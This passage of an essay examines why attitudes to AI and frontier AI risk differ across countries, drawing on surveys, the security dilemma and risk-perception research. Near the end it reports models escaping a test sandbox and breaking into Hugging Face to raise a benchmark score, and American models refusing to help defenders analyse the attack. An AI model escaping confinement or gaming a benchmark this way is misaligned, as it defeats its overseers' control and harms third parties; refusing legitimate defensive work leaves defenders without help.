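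Dong and colleagues attributed the fears to a mismatch between the traits a job requires and those people think AI can have. Respondents rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could have them. Fear fell by about one point for each requirement they thought AI could meet. The match between requirements and perceived abilities explained 0.4% of the variance among individuals but 40% of the variance among the 120 averages, one for each occupation in each country. Averaging over 500 people removes most individual variation, so a weak tendency among individuals can look like a strong national one. Some of the 40% also came from differences between jobs, since people in almost every country feared AI judges more than AI journalists. Controlling for occupation reduced the figure to 15%.

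The researchers also tested whether fear correlated with five of Hofstede's dimensions, national income, the rule of law, religiosity and several other indices. They found no significant correlation for any of the six occupations. With 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

They left out uncertainty avoidance, the most relevant dimension, but Hofstede's published scores allow a rough check. Two of the three least fearful countries have very high scores (Japan 92 and Turkey 85), and two of the three most fearful have much lower ones (the United States 46 and India 40). These four contradict the theory, which predicts more fear where scores are higher. China, with low fear and an estimated score of 30, and Saudi Arabia, with high fear and a score usually given as 80, fit it. Six countries are too few to settle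 the matter.

A Max Planck Society press release, *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, nevertheless attributed the differences to cultural factors such as historical experience with technology, media narratives and AI policies. The study did not test these explanations, and none of them is a value in Hofstede's sense.

Sai Wang tested Hofstede's dimensions more directly in *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (2025). According to a summary by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, individual characteristics mattered most, with men, younger people and the better educated viewing AI more positively. This is evidence against predicting a person's opinion from their nationality, but weaker evidence against using values to explain the gaps between countries. If most of the variation in opinion is among people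 in the same country, personal characteristics will almost automatically explain more of the total than national values will.

### Germany and China

Brauner and colleagues also ran their own comparison of 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. They suggested that individualistic Germans, who care about privacy and autonomy, would be more critical of AI than collectivist Chinese people, who might welcome it if it served the common good. They recruited through personal networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. The median age was 25 in the German sample and 28 in the Chinese one, and most participants had a degree. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about the next ten years, so only about a dozen people from each country rated any one scenario.

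The Chinese participants gave the scenarios an average value of +20 on a scale from −100 to +100, and the Germans gave them −12. The Chinese also saw less risk (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7). This is the expected difference, but the Germans weighted benefits about twice as heavily as risks in their overall judgements, while the Chinese weighted them about equally, so the difference did not arise because Germans gave more weight to risk. The two samples scored almost the same on a standard scale of positive attitudes to AI in general.

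One scenario, that AI destroys humanity, comes close to frontier AI risk. Both samples thought it unlikely, but the Germans rated it much less likely (−54) than the Chinese did (−19). The Chinese participants also rated it as riskier, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese values made people calm about catastrophe. But a dozen answers on each side are far too few to support a conclusion either way. The German participants also rated AI increasing social justice as much riskier (+83) than AI destroying humanity (−21), so some of them may have misunderstood the question.

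The main problem is that nobody measured the participants' values, and a larger sample would not have solved it. Germany and China also differ in income, government, media and industry, so a gap between them is compatible with almost any explanation. Earlier research that Brauner and colleagues cite is somewhat more helpful. Germans were less accepting than Chinese people of several technologies, including facial recognition and smart homes, which suggests an outlook that extends beyond AI. Yet in a 2022 comparison, Cornelia Sindermann and others found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more readily than a German one but did not fear it less.

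### Nature and apocalypse

In September 2026 The Straits Times republished a New York Times report as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that contained a bolder claim about national values. According to the summary, Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature, whereas Western views of it are apocalyptic.

Writers have defended both halves of this claim. On the Western half, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, argues that predictions about AI have the same structure as Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which peace follows chaos. On the Chinese half, the commentator Arnaud Bertrand argues in *What's left for us after AI?* (2026) that Chinese thinkers never treated intelligence as what makes people human. Westerners do, Bertrand says, and even named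 their species after it, so an intelligent machine threatens their identity. Some survey evidence also fits the claim. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ge and others in which Chinese people thought it less important than European Americans did to control AI, and more important to connect with it.

Both traditions could have explained the opposite result just as well, if pollsters had found the Chinese terrified of AI and the Americans calm. The Western, Christian apocalypse ends in paradise, so it suits people who expect AI to abolish disease as well as people who expect it to kill everyone. China has had apocalyptic movements of its own, such as the Yellow Turbans, Daoist rebels who proclaimed in 184 CE that a new heaven was about to replace the old one. Zhao Tingyang, the first Chinese philosopher Bertrand presents, thinks that making AI share human values could be "a suicidal mistake".

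Other countries don't divide along these lines either. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40% of respondents in both India and the United States were strongly concerned about AI, with Indonesia just behind. Saudi Arabia and Turkey, both mostly Muslim, were at opposite ends of the 20-country study of occupations. Restricting the claim to China would make it very hard to test, because a theory about traditions would then apply to only one country.

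The essay from the Social Science Research Council goes further and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy because they express ancient anxieties. This does not follow, since a prediction can have the form of an old story and still be correct. The communities Douglas described told moral tales about diseases that really killed people.

Several tests could show whether tradition affects how much people fear losing control of AI. Historians could classify countries' traditions without seeing the polls, then predict which publics have this fear. If tradition does matter, people in China who practise Daoism or Buddhism should be calmer about losing control than secular neighbours of the same age and income, and Americans who expect the end of the world should be more frightened than other Americans. Taiwan would be a particularly good test, because it shares much of the mainland's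 intellectual tradition but has a different government and recent history. The surveys would all need to ask about loss of control, not AI in general.

An ancient tradition also cannot explain a sudden change of mood. In July 2026 Semafor described a wave of anxiety about AI in China, and called it the first time in living memory that a new technology had met with apprehension there. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. The earlier optimism may also owe little to ancient thought. Semafor connects it with students and intellectuals of the early twentieth century who hoped that "Mr. Science" would cure China's weakness. Many of them blamed that weakness on Confucian tradition, which they wanted to abandon.

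The newspaper report that carried the claim about nature opens with a simpler reason for Chinese calm: Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* points instead to memories of poverty and national humiliation, and Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* to the mass layoffs of the 1990s, after which people may embrace a technology because they fear being left behind. If this recent history explains the calm, Chinese people too young to remember the layoffs should feel differently about AI from their parents, whereas the two generations should feel much the same if the cause is a value that parents pass on to their children.

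## The case for income, institutions and rivalry

Some researchers think that circumstances such as poverty and mass layoffs, rather than values, explain most of the differences in attitudes to AI that are attributed to national culture. On this view, people in Lagos and Lyon judge AI differently because they have different prospects and different governments, and each group would hold the other's opinions if it lived in the other's circumstances. Researchers usually explain what the public thinks by income and political institutions, and what governments do by rivalry with other states.

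### Income and prospects

People with identical values could reasonably hope for more from AI in a poor but growing economy and fear more from it in a rich one. A family whose income has doubled in fifteen years has good reason to expect gains from the next technology too. An AI doctor replaces nobody in a district without a doctor, but in a rich country it might replace a doctor whom people already have, and similar models threaten well-paid office jobs.

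Polls show roughly this pattern. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people in developed countries generally called AI more of a threat than people in developing countries did. But some countries are exceptions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found the most favourable attitudes in India, Singapore and Taiwan, and the least favourable in France, the Czech Republic and Poland, even though Singapore is far richer than Poland. Economic growth doesn't explain the exceptions either, since Poland has been one of Europe's fastest-growing economies since the 1990s. In the 20 countries that Dong and colleagues compared, fear of AI did not correlate significantly with national income.

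*WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Howell, 2025) reports that in a 2023 Ipsos poll of 31 countries, richer and better-educated countries trusted AI less, even though trust within countries generally rose with income and education. This reversal resembles Robinson's finding about immigrants and literacy. It counts against the idea that wealth itself makes people fearful, because if people feared AI for having more to lose, the rich should also fear it most within each country.

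The idea that people judge AI by their own prospects holds up better against this. A manager in any country may expect AI to make her more productive, while her clerk expects it to replace him, and both will worry less if the economy is creating plenty of other jobs. This version also explains sudden changes of mood, because prospects can change within a year or two. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment caused by AI has risen sharply in China within two years, among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, among senior Communist Party officials. The Party is now also concerned about how afraid the public has become.

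Prospects may affect opinion partly through people's view of technology in general. *Conditional Values* (2026) examined 24 country samples from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. It reports that optimism about science and technology was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity. Decades of growth could produce such optimism, but schooling or inherited values could too, so the result does not favour income over the other explanations.

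Income explains much less about attitudes to frontier AI risk. A loss of human control over AI would harm people in poor countries too, so they have no obvious reason to fear it less. At most, people who expect large gains from AI might accept more danger to get them.

### Democracy in 47 countries

Political institutions could matter because people get used to how their government makes decisions. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a Hungarian working paper, suggests that people who live with unexplained official decisions stop demanding explanations, and so mind less when a machine gives none. They may also have learned to defer to authority or come to defend the system they live under, including its opacity. Citizens of democracies expect explanations, which AI models are bad at giving.

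Kiss and Rosa-García used a survey that Nicole Gillespie and others published with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries, who answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The two economists used three outcomes from the survey. Acceptance came from one question about how far people approved of the use of AI. Trustworthiness combined nine questions about AI systems, including whether they are accurate and safe. Trust combined seven questions, mostly about willingness to rely on AI's output or give it information. The economists compared each country's averages with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines 60 indicators of elections, civil liberties, government, participation and political culture.

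More democratic countries had lower averages on all three outcomes. The table gives the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, when a country's democracy score is one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | No controls | Controls for population and income | Controls for AI literacy | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.77 | −0.47 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
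| Trust | −0.69 | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.17 |

The population controls were age, sex and education, and the income control was GDP per person. AI literacy was measured by people's ratings of their own AI knowledge and skill, plus the share who had received training. With all the controls, democracy no longer had a statistically significant link with trust, but it still did with the other two outcomes. The economists estimated that a country five points higher on the index, roughly the gap between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, would score only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale.

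The links became stronger without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so the result does not depend on these autocracies. Democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, gave similar results to those from 2024. This matters because opinion about AI may also affect opinion about democracy. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that people who believe AI destroys jobs become less satisfied with democracy. Fears of today's AI cannot have changed a country's institutions in 2017, but something older, such as a long industrial history, could still have produced both the institutions and the fears.

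Income is the obvious candidate explanation, but it is hard to separate from democracy in the paper's data. Acceptance was about half a point higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Controlling for democracy reduced that gap by 35%, and the gaps in trustworthiness and trust by slightly more, so Kiss and Rosa-García conclude that democracy accounts for part of all three gaps. But controlling for emerging status also weakened the link between democracy and acceptance by 47%. The sample of 47 countries is too small to determine which variable is responsible for the differences.

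The economists also tested whether cultural differences explain the link with democracy. For the 42 countries with data, they added an index of individualism that Michael Minkov and Anneli Kaasa developed from Hofstede's work. People in more individualistic countries trusted AI less, but democracy was still linked to acceptance and trustworthiness. The paper's abstract therefore describes the result as robust to cultural differences.

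That is correct with all the controls in place, but it understates the effect of culture. With controls for population and income only, a country one standard deviation more individualistic scored 0.46 lower on both trustworthiness and trust. The figures for democracy were 0.30 and 0.29, and the second was not significant. Individualism lost most of its effect only when the economists added AI literacy. But people who like AI probably use it more and so rate their own knowledge more highly. If they do, controlling for literacy removes some of the difference in opinion that the study is trying to explain. Without that control, national values predicted trust in AI at least as well as democracy did.

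One of the democracy index's five parts is political culture, so a high score may partly reflect values. Kiss and Rosa-García reduced this problem by repeating the analysis with scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties. The links with acceptance and trustworthiness remained, and the link with trust was significant even with all the controls.

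None of this tests the cultural theory of Douglas and Wildavsky, since nobody measured grid or group. One proposed mechanism is that people under authoritarian governments accept AI because they have learned to defer to authority, which is how hierarchists behave. If so, a cultural theorist would say that the institutions had produced more hierarchists. A survey that measured both worldviews and institutions could check whether people with the same worldview still accept AI to different degrees in democracies and autocracies.

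### Institutions or psychology

Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, had already reported a similar pattern in the 31 countries of the 2023 Ipsos poll. She compared countries by how "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) they were, a term psychologists use for the societies they study most. She found that people in richer, better-educated, more Western and more democratic countries were less likely to trust AI or to say they understood it. In her summary, the democracy index was the most reliable predictor.

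Howell considers several explanations. People outside the West may see machines differently. People whose officials are corrupt or inconsistent may prefer an algorithm, which at least applies the same rule to everyone. Or the difference may lie in how people decide whom to trust. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, she argues that people in many societies trust relatives, friends and neighbours, while people in WEIRD societies rely on courts, regulators and other formal institutions to deal safely with strangers. In 2023 people in WEIRD societies had almost no formal rules on AI, so they were nervous. People elsewhere could rely on their own experience and that of people close to them.

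The institutional and psychological explanations therefore complement each other more than they compete, since institutions formed the habit of trust that AI then disturbed. This also suggests that rules could reduce fear, and there is some evidence of this in privacy. In slides published by the World Bank, Brandimarte concludes that Europe's stronger data protection eases people's worries about sharing data with applications that use a lot of it.

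Howell concludes from the same idea that governments should be careful about giving in to demands for regulation, because if the mere presence of rules reassures people, they may demand rules that do nothing for their safety. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets and light regulation, published her summary, and her conclusion suits that outlook. The correlations don't depend on her conclusion, and the paper also appeared in the academic journal *AI & Society*. But the correlations cannot show that regulation is unnecessary, because people may want rules for AI for the good reason that it is dangerous.

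If her explanation is right, Europeans should have grown calmer about AI than people in other rich democracies once the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The 47-country survey began three months later and still found that people in democracies trusted AI less, but most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so later surveys would be a fairer test.

### The security dilemma

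Income and democracy may help explain why the Chinese public has been keener on AI than the American public, but not why both governments resist limits on it. Many scholars of international politics would attribute that resistance to the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. A state that arms itself only to feel safe makes its rival feel less safe, so the rival arms too, and both end up in more danger than if neither had armed.

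Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI or race ahead. The table lists A's payoff first in each pair. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, worth 4 to each. A state that holds back alone gets 0, because its rival gains a decisive lead. Racing is worth 3 if the other state holds back and 2 if it races too. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each government thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back, both will race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

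Suppose that both governments come to fear frontier AI and that the danger crosses borders. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, describes both causes of the dilemma, that no major power wants to fall behind in AI and that instability created in one country can quickly spread to others. Let the fear take *d* points from both states whenever either races. A should now restrain if *p* is greater than 2/(3 + *d*). The threshold falls from two-thirds to a half when *d* = 1, and to a third when *d* = 3. Fear makes restraint easier, but A always needs some confidence in its rival, so a government that shares the fear can still refuse limits without contradicting itself.

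Cooperation is harder if a government would rather win the race than share restraint. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, a government without fear does better by racing whatever its rival does. But enough fear can change this too, and with *d* = 3, a government that wants to win should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. Whether Washington and Beijing are in a security dilemma or simply want to win therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is.

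Events in September 2026 closely resembled the dilemma. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier AI worldwide and said this would require cooperation with China. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. Beijing nevertheless rejected the call to slow down. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Beijing also issued an updated framework of AI risks, and cites an industry analyst who said that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

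ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Donald Trump warning that regulation would help China and saying that the nation that leads in AI "wins". The United States accused China of extracting capabilities from American models, and China accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly. The Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the need for cooperation was growing, and the two governments had already agreed to open a dialogue on AI.

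The payoff table treats the two states as equals and so leaves out one reason for Beijing's refusal. The United States leads, and a freeze would preserve its lead. Amodei also wanted to keep the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had given a similar warning about safety talks. If Beijing expects restraint to leave it permanently behind, mutual restraint is worth much less to it than the 4 in the table, and it may refuse even if it fully trusts Washington.

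Secrecy lowers *p* further. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume it has none. Sheehan thinks binding limits are probably impossible for now, and recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country tests and secures its own models out of self-interest. In terms of the table, he is looking for safety measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does. He also recommends that the two sides share some safety techniques, such as one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

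Rivalry explains why American and Chinese officials can sound so similar, which culture explains badly. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. In December 2026 Gao Wen, an adviser to the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). American individualism and Chinese hierarchy would be unlikely to lead them separately to much the same conclusion.

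But rivalry explains much less well why people who face the same rival disagree. Amodei and Johnson are both Americans who want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they disagree about whether to slow down. Rivalry with China also does not explain why France and Poland are less favourable to AI than India, whose government regards China as a rival too.

### Interests as people perceive them

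Cultural theorists have a general answer to explanations based on interests. Wildavsky argued in 1987 that people learn what to want from their social relations rather than starting with ready-made interests. In the payoff table, each government is assumed to know what a lead in AI is worth and how likely its rival is to cheat, but people with different worldviews may judge both differently. An individualist may think racing is normal and winning is worth 5. A fatalist may put *p* near zero and see no point in talks. A hierarchist may be more hopeful if inspectors can enforce the rules.

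There is good evidence that the race is partly a matter of perception. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank then described a contest at least as consequential as the space race in a sponsored magazine article. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* reports that in China, the US commerce secretary's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology recalled the Opium Wars.

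The evidence shows that people judge their interests in light of their beliefs, but not that worldviews produce those beliefs. Defence contractors and technology companies profit from talk of a race, so commercial interest explains the American story at least as well as worldview does. The Chinese story is about national memory, which may affect hierarchists and egalitarians alike. Facts also shape beliefs, since a Chinese official of any worldview would have to take American chip restrictions into account.

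The cultural theorist's answer is therefore a fair objection to treating interests as given, but it isn't yet evidence for cultural theory. Researchers could test the theory by measuring the worldviews of officials or voters in both countries, giving them all the same information about the rival's AI programme, and asking how likely the rival is to keep an agreement. If hierarchists in Washington and Beijing gave similar answers, and both differed from the individualists in their own capitals, worldviews would explain some of the variation in trust. If the answers differed mainly between the two countries, then rivalry or national memory would be the better explanation.

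## The case that the danger itself shapes opinion

Explanations based on worldviews, national values and interests all trace opinions about AI to the people who hold them. A simpler explanation is that people respond to the hazard itself. People in both Ohio and Osaka find a plane crash more frightening than a bad flu season, because a crash kills many people at once and the passengers can do nothing about it. On this view, countries disagree about frontier AI because the evidence is thin and some have seen more of it than others. Their opinions should converge as the models improve and everyone sees what the models do.

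### Dread and the unknown

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues turned this idea into a research programme, the psychometric approach. In a 1978 study, they asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants rated each one on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people feel gut-level dread of it. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic hoped such research would help regulators anticipate how the public would respond to a hazard.

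The researchers averaged the ratings of each hazard and looked for scales that rose and fell together. For example, people tended to rate the hazards they dreaded as fatal and catastrophic too. Factor analysis replaces a cluster of scales with one score, called a factor. A scale's "loading" is its correlation with the factor. The average of the squared loadings across all the scales is the share of the variation that the factor explains. Slovic's group found that two factors explained most of the variation. "Dread risk" combined catastrophe, fatality and gut fear, and later studies added lack of control. "Unknown risk" combined newness, delayed effects and how little scientists and the people exposed knew about the danger.

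The pattern has lasted. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013 and found the same two factors and almost the same ranking of risks, though dread now had more influence. This stability is hard to reconcile with the view that opinion follows the evidence because, as Fox-Glassman and Weber note, the objective risks of many of the 30 items had changed since the 1970s. People seem to respond to a hazard's general character more than to its current death toll.

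### Four countries

In *Risk Perception in Poland*, the best early test across borders, Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic (1990) asked 140 Poles to rate 40 hazards on 15 scales and compared the results with earlier ones from the United States, Norway and Hungary. Two factors explained 72% of the variation in the Polish ratings. The dread scale loaded almost entirely on the first factor (0.95, against −0.03 on the second), and the "unknown to those exposed" scale loaded almost entirely on the second (0.96, against 0.02 on the first). Thirteen of the hazards were Polish worries of the time, such as food shortages and social tension, and including them made little difference to the factors.

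The participants also rated each hazard's risk to their society from 0 to 100. The table covers the 27 hazards included in all four studies.

| Country | Average rating | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Correlation with US ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.1 | 71.5 | 77.8 | |
| Poland | 38.1 | 49.3 | 85.4 | 0.87 |
| Norway | 32.4 | 46.8 | 62.5 | 0.80 |
| Hungary | 27.7 | 31.6 | 41.1 | 0.61 |

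The correlations show that Poles and Americans ranked hazards in much the same order, although Poland was communist and the United States capitalist. But correlations don't measure the overall level of fear, which differed greatly between countries. *A comparative analysis of risk perception in Hungary and the United States* (Englander, Farago and colleagues, 1986) found that Americans saw more risk than Hungarians in 84 of 90 hazards. The gap was 40 points for nuclear power, which is a closer comparison to frontier AI than a hazard such as bicycles.

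Goszczynska and colleagues attributed the levels of perceived risk to what people had heard. A large country has more accidents to report, so its people can recall more of them. Hungary was an exception because it had a larger population than Norway but less fear. They attributed this to the Hungarian press, which reported few domestic accidents. Poles, by contrast, could read an independent Catholic press and underground newspapers. Ratings in a separate Soviet study were even lower than in Hungary, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the danger still shapes opinion, but only through the news that reaches people.

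The explanation is plausible but easy to fit to four countries, since censorship can account for any country whose size gives the wrong prediction. It also fits the ratings for nuclear weapons poorly. Hungary and Poland belonged to the same military alliance and faced much the same threat of nuclear war, yet the Polish rating was more than twice the Hungarian one. Domestic accidents had nothing to do with that threat. Hungarians gave most hazards low ratings, so they may simply have preferred lower numbers.

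Even people who see the same danger may not accept it equally. CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disasters, describes a 1995 comparison in which Poles and Swedes perceived similar dangers and benefits in technology, but Poles viewed it more positively. The researchers suggested that people in the poorer country felt they had to accept the risks.

### Where AI fits

Frontier AI should score high on both factors. It is new, its makers do not fully understand it, nobody outside a few companies chose the risk, and a loss of control could kill many people at once. Familiarity may lower those scores, since people who use a chatbot every day may find AI hard to dread.

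*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) included AI among 1,004 risks, the largest collection so far. Ratings on the nine classic scales predicted 81.8% of the variation in how risky people on average thought they were. But the second factor explained little more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness and ignorance were at least as closely related to the first factor as to the second. With many more hazards, the two-factor map looked more like a single dimension of dread with several minor ones.

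These results explain why people fear some hazards more than others, whereas cultural theory tries to explain why some people fear the same hazard more than other people do. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the two factors again in the averaged ratings of 382 people, but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. *Credible Threat*, which analysed opinion on the coronavirus and climate change separately, found no clear version of the classic factors for either. Both theories could therefore be right. Dread may explain why frontier AI worries people more than a spelling checker does, while worldviews may explain who worries most.

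Dread may even widen disagreement. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) links dread to political differences among Americans, with conservatives more averse to AI when it performs tasks with serious consequences. If the same feature of a hazard affects conservatives and liberals differently, more dangerous AI would not necessarily lead them to agree.

The evidence on whether fears crowd each other out is more favourable to the psychometric approach. Hoes and Gilardi, in research summarised by the University of Zurich in 2025, found that people remained aware of AI's present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings, whereas *Risk and Culture* argued that people attend to a few dangers and neglect the rest. The finding suggests that people can fear two AI dangers at once, although it covers only the duration of a survey.

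### Scientists across borders

Members of the public rarely examine the evidence about AI themselves, so convergence may have to begin with scientists. In his classic 1992 account, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. In his account, governments ask these experts for advice when a problem is new and uncertain. Some of them take official posts, and over time their understanding of the problem changes how governments see their own interests.

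Haas's main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first suspected that environmental controls were a way to hold back poor countries, and some Chinese commentators now have a similar suspicion about calls to slow AI. Marine scientists and ecologists gained influence in several Mediterranean governments, and the countries where they were strongest, eventually including Algeria, adopted the strictest policies.

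AI has the beginnings of such a community. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023, including Stuart Russell and two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their makers' control. Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing statement, also chairs a Chinese government expert committee on AI governance. Haas expected scientists to influence policy through positions of this kind.

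The statements show that nationality does not prevent agreement, but they are weak evidence that scientists in general are converging, because the organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously.

The International AI Safety Report is a fairer test, since governments nominated its advisory panel, which represents over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It sets out a shared body of evidence but also records wide disagreement about the likelihood of losing control of AI. The evidence grew in the year between the two editions, but the United States, one of the two governments that matter most, withheld its support from the second after backing the first, according to Time magazine.

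Surveys of AI researchers also provide mixed evidence. The best-known regional comparison comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Asian respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, and North Americans in about 74. These researchers read the same papers and submitted work to the same reviewers, so having the same evidence had not led them to agree. But the comparison is ten years old, and it concerns when advanced AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be.

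Grace's later surveys show that researchers can respond quickly to events. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, their combined forecast for the same milestone moved 13 years earlier. But researchers can respond to evidence and still disagree about it. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This looks rather like the division over whether nature is robust or fragile, though Field did not measure worldviews.

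Experts may also agree for reasons other than evidence. In the Polish study, teachers, journalists and doctors in an industrial region rated nuclear power at 62, while those in a less industrial region rated it at 48. Engineers and technicians gave it 41 and 45. Goszczynska and colleagues suggested that technical people shared either knowledge or a "technocratic worldview". Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes shared values, so such a community may be partly what cultural theorists would call a group.

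Experts also do not automatically persuade everyone else. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 scenarios about AI. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. In the United States, lack of trust is a further obstacle. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

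### One incident in two countries

Cultural theorists object that an event does not by itself determine what people learn from it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) makes the related argument that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the response to a hazard, which is why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause an outcry. A break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, offers a rough test.

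In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would improve their score (*Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and paused part of its testing. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that it could run on its own computers.

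Commentators in both countries accepted these facts. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in the *Global Times*, quoted one Chinese expert who blamed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI and another who called for the two countries to cooperate on safety. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026), a former correspondent for Chinese state television, stressed the irony that Washington had been calling such models a threat. A Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), described an American worry that strict safeguards would drive customers to Chinese companies. Much of this discussion was about who makes the better product rather than about an AI that had escaped its test.

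The main argument also appeared in both the United States and China. Chen and colleagues report that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies were urging Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. American entrepreneurs who oppose restrictions fit the individualist profile, but Chinese state media do not fit the hierarchist one, which predicts alarm about powerful models that anyone can download. Commercial and national interest explains both positions more easily, since the companies use the Chinese models and Beijing wants the world to adopt them.

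Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, credits the escape with starting a reckoning over AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. Beijing warned in its September framework that AI's "self-accelerating trend" might exceed human control. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, co-wrote a paper that called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". This is some sign that the two sides' views of the danger were converging, even as they disagreed about the remedy and whom to blame.

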